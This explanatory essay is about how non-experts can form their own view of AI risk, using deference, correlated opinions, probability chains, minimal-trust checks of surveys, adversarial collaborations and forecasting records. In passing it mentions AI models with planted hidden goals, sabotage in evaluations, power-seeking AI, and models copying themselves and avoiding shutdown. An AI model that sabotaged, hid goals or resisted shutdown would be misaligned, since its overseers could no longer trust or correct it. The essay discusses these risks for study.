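Physicists sometimes plant a false signal to test both their instruments and their colleagues' ability to detect it. In September 2010, a small group at LIGO, an American observatory built to detect gravitational waves, secretly added a fake one to the data. The other scientists found it, analysed it for months and wrote a paper before learning that it wasn't real. Anthropic's auditing game tested interpretability in much the same way, by planting a goal in a model for auditors to find. A developer could repeat the game without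 telling its auditors which models had a planted fault.

Deadlines help researchers overcome their reluctance to abandon a project. The DeepMind team recommends setting a deadline in advance and, when it comes, discussing the results with someone outside the project. Researchers who still have nothing to show may extend the deadline once. A team designing a new kind of network would need longer than two weeks because each experiment takes more time.

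A company could apply the first of these practices to its belief that it can build AI safely. Before training a model, Anthropic could publish the results that would lead it to stop, such as a certain rate of sabotage in tests that suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated. It would still have an incentive to choose a threshold it expected to pass, so an outside body would need to approve the threshold. That body would also need to keep the original, because a company can quietly change a number that only its staff have seen.

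## How to form an independent view of the risk

Few people will sit on a body that approves a company's safety thresholds. Everyone else has to judge the danger of AI from papers, news reports and the opinions of better-informed people, many of whom have a stake in the answer.

Someone who takes an inside view works through the causes and arguments themselves. An outside view relies on similar past cases, or on what informed people believe. Deference means adopting a conclusion because of who holds it. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge before crossing has an inside view of its safety. A driver who reasons that modern bridges rarely collapse is taking an outside view, and a passenger who trusts the driver is deferring.

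In practice, people combine their own reasoning with deference to others. The slides for a talk called *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)* treat relying entirely on either as ridiculous. A complete inside view of when powerful AI will arrive would take expertise in economics, computer hardware, international relations and deep learning, among other things. At the other extreme, someone might believe in the danger only because Eliezer Yudkowsky does.

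### Two people who tried

Nanda recalls in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* that when he entered the field, people told him he needed an inside view. He thought this meant working out by himself, before he graduated, whether AI was dangerous and which research would help most. This seemed impossible, and he almost gave up on the field. Instead he took a year out for three internships and asked the researchers he met how their work was supposed to matter. He then joined Anthropic, and his views developed gradually as he worked. After more than a year of full-time research, he was still confused about a lot and took some things on trust.

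His main tool was paraphrase. He would ask someone why, concretely, their research would make AI safer, then repeat the answer in his own words and ask what he had got wrong. This quickly exposes gaps in understanding, because it is hard to restate an argument without following it.

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist in Finland, wrote about failing to form a view of the risk from AI. She had studied machine learning as part of her master's degree and had several years of experience in the industry. She also helped run the Finnish branch of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and many of whose members worried about AI. In 2021 she finished Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and took the risk less seriously afterwards, partly because of a passage about AIs built by aliens. She much preferred Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. She still couldn't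 say what she thought after then taking a course on AI safety.

When she asked her friends what had convinced them, the most common answer was that they had always thought AI risk was important, which was why they had started reading about it. Their reading lists hadn't changed their own minds, so it isn't surprising that the lists didn't change hers. (She later found three people with a background in machine learning whom a book had influenced deeply. It was *Superintelligence*.)

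She also noticed that she had something to lose either way, because either the danger was real and nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong, or it wasn't and a movement she loved had made an enormous mistake. In discussions she slipped into a manner that suited AI safety enthusiasts and hid her doubts, and after each course meeting she felt relieved that nobody had noticed them. Meanwhile, although she had no settled opinion, an acquaintance told her that they had become less worried about AI because she knew the technology and didn't seem worried.

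Hyvärinen was a little hard on herself. By the end, she could explain why her university's popular online course was wrong to suggest that a superintelligent system would do what people meant because it would understand what they meant. That explanation was part of an inside view, but she wanted an overall verdict, so settling a few points felt to her like no progress. Nanda also started out wanting an overall verdict but later dropped that standard.

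### What thinking for oneself is good for

For Nanda, the main reasons to think a question through are motivation, because it is difficult to work on something one doesn't believe in, and the quality of research, which depends on hundreds of small decisions that nobody else can make for the researcher. He finds the obvious reason, getting the right answer, surprisingly weak, since it isn't hard to find people who are cleverer and have thought about the problem for longer.

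Nanda gives an example in which ten good researchers all believe different things. A sensible person would give each a 10% chance of being right. But someone who divided their time equally among ten research programmes would get little done, so it may be better to pick one researcher, adopt that person's outlook completely and get to work. Nanda therefore keeps two sets of beliefs, one based on his own reasoning and another that also takes account of what other people think. He relies on the second for big decisions.

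For a reader who isn't a researcher, getting the right answer is a better reason to form an independent view than Nanda allows. Experts on AI risk disagree, so anyone who wants to defer has to choose an expert, which is hard to do well without following some of the arguments. A person who knows why an expert is worried can also tell whether news should make that expert more or less worried, without waiting to be told.

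There is also a good theoretical case for deferring. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that two people can't disagree if they reason perfectly, start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions. Real people start from different assumptions and can't be sure that others are reporting their beliefs honestly, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. But if an equally well-informed person disagrees with you, one of you has probably made a mistake, which may be yours.

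Nanda suggests asking how hard someone has thought about a question, and whether they would find out if they were wrong. Mathematicians learn whether their proofs work, while moral philosophers get much less feedback. He would trust a mathematics professor about mathematics but not about the best way to teach it. By the same test, an engineer who trains language models deserves a lot of trust about how training works, less about what models will be able to do in five years, and less still about whether AI will kill everyone, since nobody has had any feedback on that question.

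It is also fine to act before the matter is settled. Nanda compares forming an inside view to doing a PhD, which takes years even though the question is usually easier.

### When ten opinions count as one

Nanda warns about information cascades, which can mislead a reader who defers to a view because many experts share it. For example, Alice thinks a problem matters, and Nanda believes her. Bob has doubts about Alice alone but is impressed that two people agree, and Charlie is more impressed by three, even though only Alice has looked at the evidence.

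Statistics gives a way to correct for this. Suppose $n$ people each estimate something, their errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is $\sigma^2 (1 + (n-1)\rho)/n$. An average of $m$ independent people would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

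$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten people whose opinions correlate at 0.8 count as $10/8.2$, or about 1.2, independent people. Adding more people whose opinions are equally correlated hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent people, $m$, can never exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. Here that limit is 1.25.

| People asked | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
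|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Nobody has measured the correlation for opinions about AI risk, so 0.8 is only an illustration. The formula also concerns shared errors, but people may agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. Agreement alone doesn't show whether people share an error or good evidence. It helps to ask each person where their view came from and count the sources instead of the people.

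Some evidence suggests that opinions in this field move together. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. One expert, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough. He said that by the time of the interview they expected it to resemble a language model. Some interviewees named a lack of independent thought as one of the field's mistakes. The interviewer had asked interviewees to answer from their own reasoning as far as possible, and found that they disagreed on basic questions more than an outsider might expect.

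Selection has a similar effect. People who worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers, so the fact that most safety researchers are worried is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. The same applies to developers' confidence, since people who think AI is harmless are more likely to be happy building it.

### Breaking an argument into premises

One way to develop an inside view is to divide a large claim into smaller ones, give each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, and multiply the probabilities. Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report on whether, by 2070, AI that seeks power could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

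| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
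| Some systems in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until people have permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Laying the argument out like this lets a reader disagree with one part of it. Someone who expects developers to solve the technical problem can lower only the third number. The layout also shows how sensitive the total is to the estimates. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points brings the total to 12%, and lowering them by ten brings it to just under 2%. Carlsmith asked outside reviewers for their own numbers, and their totals ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. By May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

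Yudkowsky and others object that multiplying long chains of probabilities tends to produce answers that are too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about an even chance at each, which came to roughly 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the reasoning had a flaw. A candidate who survives the first three stages has turned out to be stronger than people thought, so his chances at the fourth should be well above even. People often forget this adjustment. They are also reluctant to give any premise a probability as high as 98%, and six premises at 80% each multiply to only 26%.

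A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's premises, for example, leave out people who deliberately use AI to do harm. On the other hand, a chain that omits a necessary step gives too high an estimate.

A useful check is to build the opposite chain, multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed for a good outcome. If six things must go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 26% and the chance of disaster is 74%. If someone's two chains give very different answers, at least one of them contains numbers that the person doesn't really believe. It also helps to write down a direct guess for the whole claim first, to compare with the chain's result.

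Nanda recommends a looser exercise, in which the reader opens a blank document, sets a timer for an hour, and writes out the case that AI safety is the most important problem to work on. A reader who runs out of things to say then goes back and argues against whatever seems doubtful.

### Following a claim down to its evidence

The quality of a probability estimate depends on the facts behind it, and most people get those facts second-hand. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, described what he calls minimal-trust investigations. He picks one question, suspends his trust in other people as far as he can, and studies the evidence until he understands it for himself. To find out whether insecticide-treated nets prevent malaria, for example, he went beyond the summaries to the original trials and asked whether people who receive the nets use them.

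This takes so long that nobody could do it for everything they believe. Karnofsky does it occasionally, and gains a better sense of which sources to trust the rest of the time. The procedure for a claim about AI might look like this:

1. Write the claim down precisely, with its number.
2. Find the study that produced the number, and read the methods and tables as well as the abstract.
3. Check who took part, who is missing, and what question they answered.
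4. Redo any arithmetic that you can.
5. Look for the best critic of the study and see whether the criticism affects your claim.
6. Note the point at which you stopped checking, and whom you are trusting from there on.

A small example is the claim in the abstract of Field's 2025 survey that only 21% of AI experts have heard of instrumental convergence. In the results section, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. One of the tables shows that 63% had never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more, so at least the other 37% had heard of it. Experts do seem to know this idea less well than standard machine learning, but the gap is smaller than the abstract suggests.

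The same survey compares safety researchers with academics and people in industry. The nine averages it gives for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, to two decimal places, as one would expect if only seven had answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. Field concludes that unfamiliarity with safety research is strongly associated with lower concern. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks is −0.23, which means that one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

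These checks need only the paper and a calculator. The survey still has some value, and Field is open about most of its limits. But someone who read only the abstract would believe a false claim and be too confident in the explanation.

### Finding out what two sides disagree about

When informed people disagree, it helps to know which facts would lead them to agree. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to identify those facts. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

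The project, which Open Philanthropy paid for, had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, referred by Open Philanthropy staff and other people in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

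At the start of the study, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the arguments weren't what had changed their estimates. The two groups could summarise each other's positions well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

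The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Progress on ordinary capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were poor cruxes, though people often argue about them. A good crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which is another sign that these opinions aren't independent.

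The sceptics and the concerned group differed much more about timing than about whether AI was dangerous. Both thought AI would very likely exceed people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as a collapse in population or well-being, over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, and was readier to rely on arguments with many steps.

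One reader of the results suggested that the concerned group had little choice but to rely on a long argument, because people who predict a break with the past can't use history to make their case. Another reader agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that it didn't make the group's position stronger. In that reader's view, a long argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their accuracy probably isn't strong enough to outweigh the poor record of long arguments about the future. Both points seem right, but they don't establish how large the risk is.

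It is not unusual for adversarial collaborations to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

A reader who wants to defer to both groups has to choose how to combine their estimates of 0.12% and 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the two odds and takes the square root. That gives 1.7%. The two answers differ by a factor of six, and no expert can choose between them for the reader without taking a side.

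Two friends can use the same method in an afternoon. Each writes down an estimate of the risk and an event that would change it, then checks that the numbers are consistent. If $R$ is the risk and $E$ is the event,

$$P(R) = P(E)\,P(R \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(R \mid \text{not } E)$$

Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, thinks a certain warning sign has a 25% chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise the estimate to 22% if it did. If the sign hasn't appeared by then, the estimate has to fall to 6%, because $0.25 \times 22 + 0.75 \times 6 = 10$. A person who would become more worried after a bad sign but wouldn't relax at all without one has made a mistake.

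### What surveys of experts can supply

Surveys can show how widely opinions vary and whether they are changing. The best source for change over time is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2039. The median superforecaster said 2047. The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would misstate the result. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the implied probability by 2050 is about 40%. The definition is also demanding, because the system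 has to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The LEAP panel's questions have caused problems before. An early one offered three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, with no way to reject all three. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* described an error in how the institute had presented the answers, which involved predictions about the panel itself. The institute corrected the wording.

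AI Impacts, a research group, has run much larger surveys. In late 2023 it questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Wording mattered even more for dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a firm view. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, but its results can be compared with the earlier ones only where the questions match.

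Field surveyed experts to find out why they disagree about AI risk. He got answers from 111 of the 1,090 people he emailed, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. Respondents tended to fall into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other sees future AI as an agent that will want to preserve itself, and is more cautious about building it. On a scale from 1 to 5, academics gave an average of 2.93 to the statement that people can always turn AIs off, and safety researchers gave 1.29. Some participants also read a short warning from a leading researcher while others read an ordinary news story, and it made little difference which they read. This counts somewhat against Field's suggestion that sceptics just haven't encountered the arguments, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

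Estimates of "the risk" from different surveys often refer to different outcomes, so one person could consistently give a different answer to each. Carlsmith considered a permanent loss of human control by 2070, and AI Impacts asked about outcomes as bad as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

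### How past forecasts fared

Nobody can yet score forecasts about 2100, but some of the people who made them also made short-term forecasts. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast risks to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

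By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. AI was an exception. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored much higher than people had expected on three benchmarks and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most.

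Later forecasts were wrong in the same way. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader cautioned that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3.1 hours.

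If forecasts of AI performance on benchmarks keep turning out too low, a reader can reasonably adjust the next ones upwards. This doesn't extend to forecasts of what AI would do in real work, which have sometimes been far too high. The forecasting record is also only weak evidence about catastrophe. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI this century, so faster progress should change their expected dates more than their view of whether AI would develop goals that threaten people.

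### Working through one question

The methods are easier to judge on a specific question, such as whether scientific understanding of AI is falling behind its capability. This is true, and will stay true for several years, only if capability is growing quickly, new behaviour is appearing faster than researchers can explain it, and nothing, including research done by AI, reverses this soon. The first condition has the strongest evidence, and the third is a forecast. The second is the best one to investigate because it concerns the present and nobody has measured it well.

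A minimal-trust investigation of that premise is short. A reader might start from the claim that researchers can explain about a quarter of what a model does. That figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues' own judgement of their graphs, which covers one method and one model. The reader then knows that understanding is limited, but not whether the share is rising or falling.

The number of people who say that understanding lags is weaker evidence than it might seem, because many of them rely on the same few studies, most of them from Anthropic, and some would benefit from more funding for such research. Agreement from someone like Eric Horvitz, who works at a different kind of company and studied AI long before language models, is stronger evidence than agreement from another interpretability researcher.

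The last step is to decide in advance which findings would count as evidence. The table pairs evidence that should make a reader more confident that understanding is falling behind with evidence that should make them less confident.

| What to look at | Suggests understanding is falling behind | Suggests understanding is keeping up |
|---|---|---|
| The same measurement on successive models | Researchers can explain a smaller share of prompts on each new model | The share holds steady or rises |
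| Whether knowledge carries over | A method stops working on the next model, as reading written reasoning became less reliable with GPT-6 Astra | A finding holds for other developers' models, as the one about Claude's working memory did |
| Planted faults | Auditors miss faults in new models of a kind they used to catch | Auditors find them without seeing the training data |
| Predictions made before training | New models keep surprising the people who study them | Researchers beat a simple forecast that the next model will behave like the last |
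| Who finds serious faults | Users or victims, as when Hugging Face found the break-in | Developers before release, as with GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Time from release to explanation | The delay grows | The delay shrinks |

Some of this evidence deserves much more weight than the rest. For each item, a reader can ask how much more likely it would be if understanding were falling behind than if it were keeping pace. A measurement repeated on several models would be strong evidence, because its results would probably differ between the two cases. A single fault that escaped testing is weak evidence, since some faults would escape even if understanding were improving quickly. Published delays fall in between, and companies can lengthen them by keeping results private.

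Readers should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Ten articles about one METR update are still one piece of evidence, and a correct explanation of one model's behaviour doesn't become stronger because several people have praised it. Two laboratories provide more evidence than one if they test different models with different tools and get the same answer.
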